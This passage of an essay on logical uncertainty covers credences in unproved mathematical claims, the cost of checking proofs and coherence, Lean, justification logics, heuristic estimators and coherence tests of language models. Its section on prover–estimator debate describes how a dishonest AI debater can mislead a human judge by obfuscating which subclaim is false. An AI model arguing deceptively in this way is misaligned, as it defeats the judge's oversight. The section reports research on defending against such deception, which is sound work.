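| Theorems that an efficient program can list get prices near 1 before their proofs appear | a listed theorem is worth $1 at every plausible stage | still holds |
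| A claim that is neither provable nor refutable has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1 | the claim holds at some plausible stage and fails at another | still holds |
| The limiting prices of A and not-A add up to 1 | exactly one of the two tickets is worth $1 | they add up to at most 1 |
| A and not-not-A have the same limiting price | the two tickets are always worth the same | not-not-A may have a higher price |

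Conditional prices should also remain definable, since a trader can build a bet on A given B from tickets on "A and B" and on B. The limiting prices obey Weatherson's axioms, because a trader could profit from any lasting violation.

Expected values are harder to preserve in these markets. *Logical Induction* treats a claim as a variable that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if its negation is true, and the theory must prove that the variable has a value. For an intuitionist, this means proving "A or not A". Similarly, when the market predicts a sequence of unknown bits, the prices of "the next bit is 1" and "the next bit is not 1" add up to less than 1 in the limit unless the theory has an axiom that each bit is either 1 or not 1.

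The fourth row of the table implies that if Heyting arithmetic proves neither C nor not-C, the price of "C or not C" must converge to less than 1, and so must the sum of the prices of C and not-C. Heyting arithmetic does not prove the disjunction in this case, so at some plausible stage a ticket on it is always worthless. If the ticket's price approached 1, a trader could exploit the market by selling more and more tickets at a limited total risk.

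Weatherson's axioms allow such a gap, but here every claim that Heyting arithmetic leaves open must have one. Martin Smith argues that even an intuitionist needs a reason to doubt a particular instance of excluded middle. If he is right, this requirement is hard to accept, because the reasoner has learned nothing about C that would count as such a reason.

Let Dₙ again be the claim that the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7. Paying out on constructive truth changes nothing for these claims. Heyting arithmetic proves "Dₙ or not Dₙ" for every n, so the sum of the prices of Dₙ and its negation on day n approaches 1. If the digits are pseudorandom, the price of Dₙ on day n still approaches 0.1.

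## Checking a proof and checking a credence

Someone who reports a credence of 0.9 in Goldbach's conjecture G has no proof of G. Another person can still check whether the credence coheres with the first person's other credences, rerun the computation that produced it, or look up how accurate earlier credences were. These checks take vastly different amounts of work, and only a proof would establish G.

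### The cost of each check

A computer can check a formal proof with little computation by going through it line by line. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow built this into their definition of a proof system. *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2009) describes such a system as a function, computable in polynomial time, that turns strings of symbols into valid formulas and reaches every valid formula. The string is the proof, and computing the function shows which formula it proves. The definition sets no limit on the length of the string, so a claim may have no proof short enough for anyone to write down.

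Some proof checkers fit this definition only loosely. Lean's checker can carry out calculations itself, which keeps proofs short. One could define the digits of π in a few lines and then assert D, the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit is a 7, "by calculation". If the digit is a 7, those lines are a valid proof, but the checker would have to calculate the digit to verify the proof.

Coherence is harder to check. Suppose a bookmaker prices 100 sentences built from 300 letters in classical propositional logic. By Paris's theorem, the prices are coherent if they are a weighted average of rows of the truth table, which has 2^300 rows. The evidence can still be short, because of a theorem about linear systems that Kokkinis (2017) uses for a related purpose in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Justification Logic*. If r equations and inequalities have a solution in non-negative numbers, they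 also have one in which at most r of the numbers are positive, and none of these takes long to write down. Here there are 101 equations, one for each price and one requiring the weights to add up to 1. The bookmaker can therefore supply at most 101 rows with their weights, and the second party can easily verify the averages.

Finding the rows is the difficult part. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding coherence is NP-complete. A positive answer therefore has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time, but finding the answer is as hard as any problem in NP. Simone Bova and Tommaso Flaminio proved the same for Łukasiewicz's logic in 2010, although its propositional letters can take infinitely many values.

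Incoherence generally has no such short certificate. A gambler who has found winning stakes must show that the bookmaker loses in all 2^300 rows of the truth table. There would always be a short way to show this only if NP = coNP, in which case some proof system would have a short proof of every propositional tautology. In arithmetic the positions are reversed, and the bookmaker may have no certificate of coherence.

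Intuitionistic logic makes the check harder still. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that deciding whether a formula is a theorem of intuitionistic propositional logic is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A price of 0 for a sentence is coherent exactly when the sentence is not a theorem, so deciding coherence is at least as hard. Unless NP = PSPACE, which few people expect, some coherent books have no short certificate. Limiting the depth of case splits makes the check easier. Baldi and Hosni obtain polynomial time for their belief functions under some restrictions, though the exponent grows quickly with the depth.

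A logical inductor's price comes from a deterministic program, so anyone can confirm it by running the program again, which takes as much computation as the original run. Succinct proofs of computation would let a second party confirm it with far less work, but would show only that the program returned this price. Anyone can also check, once and for all, the theorem that the program is a logical inductor, but the two facts together are compatible with a price of 0.99 for D.

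Checking a record of past credences takes little computation, provided that nobody could alter it afterwards, but the claims must first be settled. It takes about 60 roughly independent settled claims to tell whether the claims to which a forecaster gives 0.9 come true 90 per cent of the time or only 80 per cent. People have calculated more than 10^14 digits of π, so we can find out whether the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on up to the 10^14th digit is a 7. Those 14 results are too few to show reliably whether 0.1 or 0.2 was the better credence that each digit is a 7.

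| Object of the check | Cost | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof with every step written out | polynomial in the proof's length | the formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Coherence in classical or Łukasiewicz propositional logic | NP-complete, but cheap once someone supplies valuations and weights | the prices allow no sure loss |
| Coherence in intuitionistic propositional logic | at least as hard as any PSPACE problem | the same, for tickets that pay on proof |
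| Depth-bounded belief functions | polynomial at a fixed depth, under restrictions | the constraints can hold together at that depth |
| A logical inductor's price | a complete rerun, or much less with a succinct proof | the program returned that price |
| Past credences | little computation and a long wait | how well the credences matched the results |

### Proofs as programs

Under the standard explanation of intuitionistic logic, a proof of "if A then B" is a method that turns proofs of A into proofs of B. Haskell Curry and William Howard found that this description can be taken literally. A claim corresponds to a type, which specifies what a program takes in and returns, and a proof corresponds to a program of that type. A proof of "there is an x with property F" is a pair of a number and a proof that the number has the property. A computer checks a proof by checking that the program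 has the right type, much as a compiler checks ordinary code.

Euclid's argument that there is a prime above every number n is a simple example. As a program, it calculates 1·2·3·…·n + 1 and returns the smallest factor greater than 1. This factor is prime, and it exceeds n because dividing the calculated number by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1. For n = 5, the program calculates 121 and returns 11. The proof therefore gives a procedure for finding a prime above n as well as showing that one exists.

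A constructive proof of G would contain a program that takes an even number and returns two primes with that sum. But if G is true, a program that tries every pair of smaller primes will also find them, whatever logic the proof of G uses. The program contained in a proof is more useful if it is faster than a search, or if no calculation can recognise a correct answer. For example, someone looking for a number of steps after which a given program will never halt cannot confirm a guess by running the program.

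In 1990, the computer scientist Timothy Griffin discovered that classical proofs can also be read as programs if the programming language allows a program to return to an earlier point and give a different answer. The program for "A or not A" first answers "not A". If it is later given a proof of A, it goes back and answers "A", using that proof. The verifier in Hintikka's game wins in the same way when the rules allow taking back moves. The first answer from such a program is therefore not reliable evidence for A or for not A.

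### Excluded middle in Lean

Computers can check classical proofs as well as constructive proofs, which are programs. Lean, for example, has constructive basic rules but also an axiom of choice, from which its library derives excluded middle. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks finished proofs, treats this axiom as a constant with a type but no definition. The kernel needs only the type to check that a proof uses the axiom correctly. A proof that uses the axiom may not work as a program, but it is just as easy to check, and Lean can list the axioms that any proof relies on.

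A recent example is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It implies that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, a relative of the determinant. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) recounts how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November 2026, both with Lean versions. Lean's standard library uses the axiom of choice even for polynomials, so proofs built on it normally depend on excluded middle, and Lean's kernel accepts them.

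Excluded middle may not be necessary for this result. The claim about permanents is that for every polynomial bound there is a size n at which computing the permanent takes more operations than the bound allows. Over the complex numbers, a finite calculation can decide whether a particular n is such a size. The claim therefore has the form covered by Friedman's theorem, so if Peano arithmetic or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory proves it, the intuitionistic version of that theory does too.

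A proof is generally checkable if a computer can recognise a correct application of each rule, and excluded middle is as easy to recognise as any other rule. An intuitionist who distrusts excluded middle can apply Gödel's translation to a classical proof and check the result, which is not much longer. The translated conclusion is sometimes weaker than the original, so the intuitionist may learn less from the proof.

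### What the kernel leaves unchecked

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Suppose someone writes G as "for every even number n above 2 there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are prime, then p + q = n". The intended statement says that p and q are prime *and* add up to n. The faulty version has a trivial proof: let p be 4 and choose any q. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" part is false, which makes the conditional true. Lean would accept this proof, and a hurried reader might not notice the error in the statement.

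Definitions cause similar trouble. Lean defines division by zero as 0, and it also defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. If someone forgets these conventions, a formal statement can be easier or harder to prove than the one on paper. Even D changes meaning if someone counts the 3 before the decimal point as the first digit.

Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker result than they wanted. Because the proof is correct, Levine traces the failure to the original definition of what the tool should do. Something similar happened in November 2025, when Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Early reports described the problem, which had been open for about thirty years, as solved, but it has two versions and the proof covered only the easier one.

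A second party therefore does not have to read Alpöge's 17 million lines on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but someone who understands the subject must read the final statement and every definition it depends on. This is far less work than reading the proof. The second party also has to trust the kernel, though different people can write separate checkers and compare the results.

### Artemov and Kuznets's test

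Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets define logical omniscience in terms of the effort checking takes. The usual logic of knowledge has a symbol for "the agent knows that". Its agents are logically omniscient, so an agent who knows the product of two large primes also knows the primes. Various repairs filter this knowledge, for example by counting only claims the agent is aware of. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) object that such filters usually destroy the agent's ability to reason, and that the filters don't explain why adults can learn a non-losing strategy for noughts and crosses but nobody has one for chess.

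Their alternative compares two lengths. Let K be a valid statement in some system that the agent knows F.

1. The system passes the weak test if F always has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of K.
2. It passes the strong test if an algorithm can also construct a proof of F from K in polynomial time.

The length of K matters because a statement of knowledge should include what is needed to establish its claim. Nobody could know that Fermat's last theorem was true just from reading its statement. In contrast, when the proof assistant Coq verified the four colour theorem, it produced a long program from which another computer can recover and check the whole proof.

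The usual logic of knowledge fails both tests under standard assumptions. "The agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, so passing the weak test would require a short proof of every tautology, and hence NP = coNP. Passing the strong test would require P = NP. Requiring agents to start with only the axioms and derive everything else does not help, because they can still reach the same theorems with longer proofs.

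Artemov and Kuznets then add information to the statement of knowledge a little at a time.

| What the statement of knowledge includes | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| only that the agent knows F | fails unless NP = coNP | fails unless P = NP |
| the number of steps n, where n adds n to the statement's length | passes if one measures proofs in lines | not established |
| how the steps fit together | passes even if one measures proofs in symbols | not established |
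| also which axiom scheme each starting point uses | passes | passes |

The last row is a justification logic. Its statements have the form t:F, read "t is a reason for F", where the term t records how the reason was built. If s is a reason for "if A then B" and t is a reason for A, then s·t is a reason for B. Artemov devised the first of these logics in the 1990s to make the explanation of intuitionistic proofs precise. Its terms stand for proofs in Peano arithmetic.

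Justification logics can be built with or without excluded middle. *On Intermediate Justification Logics* (Pischke, 2020) studies them over intuitionistic logic, classical logic and the logics between them. In each case, every theorem has a term that the logic proves to be a reason for it.

The test gives a sensible result for D. With known methods, a term that proves or refutes D would have more than 10^100 symbols, so nobody can state such knowledge, and nobody has it. But the test does not limit what an agent can know. An agent that held terms of that length would pass, because its statements of knowledge would be equally long. Passing the test also doesn't help anyone find a proof of F, because the test doesn't supply the term. The published results cover only what an agent knows outright, and leave knowledge that depends on assumptions to future work.

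A logical inductor fails the test if a price close to 1 counts as knowledge. Its prices for a sequence of theorems approach 1 no matter how quickly the proofs get longer, and a price is only a few digits long. Any account that assigns high credence to a claim without a short proof fails in the same way, so its credences need some other kind of support.

### Checks that leave a small doubt

It is sometimes possible to check a claim with high probability without a complete proof. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and someone else says that one is red and the other green. The holder puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the other person can see them and always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, each answer is a guess,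 and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

In the general definition of an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who works in polynomial time. Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in *A logic of interactive proofs*, express two requirements on this exchange in a justification logic with probabilities. If the prover has a reason t for A, a sufficiently complex exchange convinces the verifier that t is a reason for A with probability at least 1 − 1/n^k, where n measures the complexity of the exchange and k can be as large as one likes. If t is not a reason for A, the probability that the verifier is convinced is at most 1/n^k. An ordinary certificate is the special case without coin tosses, in which the prover sends t and the verifier checks it.

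Unlike a mathematician's doubt about G, the remaining doubt comes from the verifier's own coin tosses, so the verifier can calculate it and reduce it by running more rounds. A third party who reads only a record of the exchange may learn nothing, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

Succinct proofs of computation solve this problem by replacing the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a function that the prover cannot predict or control. Building on work by Joe Kilian, Silvio Micali showed in 1994 how such a proof could certify a long computation, with checking time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's running time. The prover must still do the whole computation, plus some extra work, and the guarantee holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power. Nobody could use the method to certify the digit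 in D, because the prover would first have to calculate it.

### Probabilities for reasons

A mathematician may doubt that a long manuscript contains a valid proof but have little doubt about the theorem. *First Steps towards Probabilistic Justification Logic* (Kokkinis, Maksimović and colleagues) can express this difference because it assigns separate probabilities to A and to t:A, the statement that t is a reason for A. Its models consist of weighted possible worlds, each of which specifies which terms are reasons for which claims. The underlying logic does not assume that a claim with a reason is true, so t can stand for weaker evidence than a proof, such as a rumour.

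Suppose that v proves a lemma with probability 0.9, and u proves with probability 0.8 that the lemma implies the theorem. If the two are independent, u·v proves the theorem with probability at least 0.9·0.8 = 0.72. Without independence, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The gap widens in long arguments. If each of a hundred steps is correct with probability 0.99, the probability that all are correct is about 0.37 with independence, but the guaranteed minimum without it is 0. An earlier system by Robert Milnikel assumed independence throughout, which is hard to defend when the same person wrote every step.

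The logic still requires probability 1 for every theorem of the underlying propositional logic, which is logical omniscience again. It also requires certainty that t is a reason for A whenever the logic proves this. The second requirement is much milder, because a computer can check in polynomial time whether the logic proves such a statement, if the statement lists the axioms used. To represent an unchecked manuscript, one has to use a variable instead of a written-out term.

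*Semirings of Evidence* (Baur, 2023) treats terms as expressions to calculate with, so the same term can yield a level of trust, a cost or a probability. To calculate trust, one multiplies along a chain of reasoning and takes the largest result when there are several separate arguments. The proof with trust 0.72 and a second proof with trust 0.6 would together give 0.72. But if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.28·0.4, or about 0.89. Mathematicians become more confident when a second proof appears, so taking the maximum discards useful evidence.

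In *Probabilistic Justification Logic*, Kokkinis, Ognjanović and Studer also allow reasons for probabilities. For example, t can be a reason for "D has probability 0.1", where t is the argument that the digits of π behave like random ones. Their main illustration is a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Someone who believes whatever has a probability above 0.99 believes of each ticket that it will lose, and so seems committed to believing that they all will. The logic can block this step by forbidding the combination of two reasons that each rest on a high probability. The same restriction would stop a mathematician who accepts a thousand likely conjectures from concluding that all of them are true.

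The probabilities add little to the computational difficulty of reasoning. Kokkinis proved in *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* that when probabilities do not apply to other probabilities, deciding what follows is no harder than in the underlying justification logic. With nested probabilities, deciding whether a statement can be true is PSPACE-complete.

A second party who receives the statement about D can therefore see which reason supports the credence and check how it combines with others. But D is only a letter here, and the reason is a variable whose connection with 0.1 is assumed. According to *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024), one established reading of justification logic treats reasons as evidence that need not be conclusive. On that reading, someone still has to judge whether the apparent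 randomness of the digits supports 0.1 rather than 0.9, and the rules for combining terms do not help with this.

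## Arguments and audits for credences short of proof

Number theorists use arguments that fall short of proof to estimate numbers, treating two facts as independent until somebody finds a connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether a computer program could do this in general. Their hypothetical program, a heuristic estimator, takes a claim and a set of written arguments and returns a probability. A proof checker gives no answer until it receives a complete proof, whereas an estimator always gives a best guess, which further arguments can change.

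### Twin primes and Goldbach's conjecture

We can estimate how many pairs of primes x and x + 2 there are below a million. A number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the chance that both are true is about 1/ln² x. Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

Then somebody notices that x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. Division by 3 lowers the estimate. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Together, the corrections for all primes multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, which brings it to 8,250. The true count is 8,169.

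The same reasoning gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, since the expected number of pairs grows without limit. It also gives probability 1 to the false claim that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, unless it takes into account that one of them is always even. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities account only for luck, not for the chance that everyone has missed a connection.

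We can apply the method to Goldbach's conjecture (G). An even number just above 4·10^18, where the computer verification ends, should be the sum of two primes in about 10^15 ways. If the candidate pairs are independent, the chance that none of them consists of two primes is roughly e^(−10^15), and including all larger even numbers barely changes this. Someone can accept this calculation and still have credence 0.9 in G, because the remaining 0.1 is a guess about undiscovered structure in the primes, which the calculation doesn't estimate.

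For D, the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7, the presumption gives 0.1 immediately. It can also give less obvious probabilities about finite calculations, such as the probability that the hash function SHA-256 turns some 256-bit string into 256 zeros. Nobody can search all 2^256 strings, but if the outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that at least one is all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

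### How arguments move an estimate

Fermat's last theorem illustrates the revisions step by step. The first estimate is a 2.8 per cent chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers.

1. Checking a = 6 with b up to 6 finds no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent.
2. Any solution with a common factor comes from a smaller solution. Counting only the others lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent.
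3. Both fourth powers and sums of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are more common near the bottom of the relevant range, so they coincide more often. This raises the estimate to 1.7 per cent.
4. Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2 per cent.

Checking a modest number of further cases brings the probability of no solution to 99.99 per cent.

The first estimate is badly wrong for cubes. It gives probability 1 to a solution, although only about three are expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

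Christiano and colleagues think such large revisions are unusual. They sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They add that this figure depends on their own sense of what is convincing, because nobody has a formal test for it.

### The conditions on an estimator

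The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have, though no estimator known at the time had all six. It should return the right value for constants, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if arguments are repeated or reordered. It should also presume independence unless an argument suggests a link.

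Simple methods for assigning credences fail easily. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then assigns ½ to each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of them is 1, so a gambler could sell the estimator a ticket on each product for $0.50, with each ticket paying $1 if its product is 1, and would collect $2 and pay out $1.

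In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further condition to narrow the search. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

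Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The condition of iterated estimation is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, an estimator with no arguments must expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90. If it expected a rise, it should already have raised its estimate. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that an estimate based on some of the arguments not help predict the error of the estimate based on all of them.

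Both conditions are hard to use because they concern how the estimator estimates its own output. A program might satisfy the first by detecting expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), without improving any other estimate.

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external standard called accuracy. It requires the estimator's errors, over a chosen collection of problems, to be uncorrelated with each of the simpler estimates it combines. Linear regression can achieve this, but it requires the correlations between the simpler estimates. They proved that calculating these correlations can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, even for two estimates of the average product of normally distributed variables. They also found an approximate method, but it can become extremely slow when the estimates nearly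 coincide.

Accuracy can also conflict with common sense. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row with no two in the same column. One can estimate it from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total, and regression combines these three estimates into one that is accurate over tables of random positive and negative numbers. But for a 3-by-3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is negative, although no product in the sum is negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate avoids this, but the result is no longer accurate in the required sense. The 2024 paper ends without a condition that its authors find satisfactory.

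It also leaves open how to handle selective arguments. If Y is a sum of many terms, someone could present a calculation of all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. A second party could rerun an agreed estimator on the same arguments and confirm the result, but this would not show that the arguments were a fair selection. The second party could, however, always add another argument.

### Arguments or a track record

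A logical inductor would raise its price for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above only after traders who used such arguments had made money on other claims. A heuristic estimator should respond to an argument the first time it appears, which is an advantage for a single conjecture like G. Still, the case for the presumption of independence is partly inductive. Christiano and colleagues compare themselves to a reasoner who has noticed that a certain kind of argument often predicts well and is trying to work out why.

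More recent work has a narrower goal. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the quantity's structure can estimate it at least as well. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the algorithm is given a formal explanation of a neural network's structure. This explanation may be as large as the network and unreadable to people.

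*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) established a case of this for simple networks with random weights. Sampling would run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. The paper's algorithm instead passes a summary of the whole distribution (averages, correlations and some higher-order terms) from one layer to the next. For a network of fixed depth with n units per layer and a sufficiently small target error ε, it takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial. In experiments with 256 units per layer and more common kinds of unit, the algorithm beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

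The 2022 paper had already described this way of passing on summaries as inadequate for a general estimator. Random weights are a favourable case because they contain little hidden structure that could undermine the presumption of independence. The networks people use are trained, and training creates such structure.

### Prover–estimator debate

A person or program can easily mislead a heuristic estimator by choosing which arguments it receives. AI debate is an attempt to get reliable answers from such people or programs by giving them an opponent. In the original form, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining point is simple enough for a human judge.

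A dishonest debater can exploit the splitting. Suppose N is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that N is composite without revealing a factor. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says of each interval that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these subclaims is false, but neither can tell which without factoring N.

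*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.

Suppose there are ten intervals and the debate lasts one round. The estimator can say that exactly one interval contains the smaller factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each subclaim that a particular interval contains no factor then has probability 0.9, but the probability that all ten subclaims are true is 0. If the prover picks an interval at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Its average gain is zero, even though nobody has found a factor.

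Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works in general. For every prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round. That term is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q must stay small. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find it.

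To be sure of winning, an honest prover also needs its argument to be stable. Suppose that each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and that the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ·ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Errors must reverse at least a quarter of these favourable studies to destroy the majority, so "most studies find that it works" is 4-stable, however many studies there are.

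Mathematical proofs are much less stable. If a proof needs all q of its steps, each step can be wrong only 1/q of the time and yet exactly one step can always be wrong, so ρ is q. In a debate with d rounds of splitting, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). With three rounds, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but 1/10,000 for a proof split into ten steps each time. The guarantee is therefore weakest for proofs, the kind of argument mathematicians trust most. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

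Stability is also hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which three of the authors later corrected. Even with the right definition, the protocol rejects a claim that the prover knows is true if the prover has only unstable arguments for it. The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, so debate does not produce a credence in G or D that neither side could already justify.

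The results hold on average over many questions and do not guarantee that the answer to any one of them is correct. Systematic mistakes by the human judge remain a problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose information they should not.

### Testing a language model for coherence

A language model will state a probability for almost any claim, often without a usable argument. An auditor can ask it about several related claims and check whether the answers are consistent. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this method on systems whose answers are hard to check directly. They found that a superhuman chess engine gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records that would get worse over time.

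The following year Paleka, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues turned such failures into a sum of money. They asked models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to forecast events and logical combinations of those events. The auditor then trades against the forecasts. Moving the price of a sentence from b to c earns ln(c/b) if the sentence is true and ln((1 − c)/(1 − b)) if it is false. If a model gives A probability p and not-A probability q, the largest profit that the auditor can guarantee is

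−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is 0 when p + q = 1. If a model gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that one of them must win, the profit is about 0.04. A given error produces a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for not-A yield a profit of 0.01, while 0.01 and 0.89 yield 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1.

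Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts improved only on the checks used for the adjustment and became no more accurate. Consistency can therefore help identify good forecasters even if it isn't what makes their forecasts good.

These questions were about world events, but the same checks work for mathematical claims connected by an implication or a reduction. The auditor must choose a logic first, because credences of 0.3 in A and 0.2 in not-A fail the check above, yet an intuitionist may hold them coherently.

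A failed consistency check proves that something is wrong, but passing doesn't show that a model's credences are accurate. Suppose a model is asked about the 100th decimal digit of π and gives 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits. It gives 0.95 to "the digit is odd" and 0.09 to "the digit is not a 7". These answers are consistent, so no check based only on the logical relations between them will find a fault. But the digit is 9. The model's squared error, summed over the ten digits, is 1.81, about twice the 0.90 it would have got by giving every digit 0.1.

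### Testing calibration

Checking the digit exposes the error at once, and calibration tests check many claims together. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to give a confidence with each answer to simple arithmetic problems. The researchers could calculate the right answers, so they could compare the model's confidence with its success rate. The two matched well on familiar kinds of problem and moderately well on new ones.

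Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on conjectures that were still open when a model gave its credences. Such a test is possible now that AI systems settle old problems every month, but it would need credences recorded before the proofs appeared, from models whose training data did not contain the results. The settled conjectures would also not be a random sample, because problems that current methods can solve are settled first, and a false conjecture with a small counterexample may be settled sooner than a true one that needs a long proof.

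The results are not independent either. Hundreds of theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof of it in November 2026 established all their conclusions at once, as Yates recounts. A model that had given each conclusion a credence of 0.95 would appear to have hundreds of successes, but nearly all would reflect a single correct opinion about the hypothesis.
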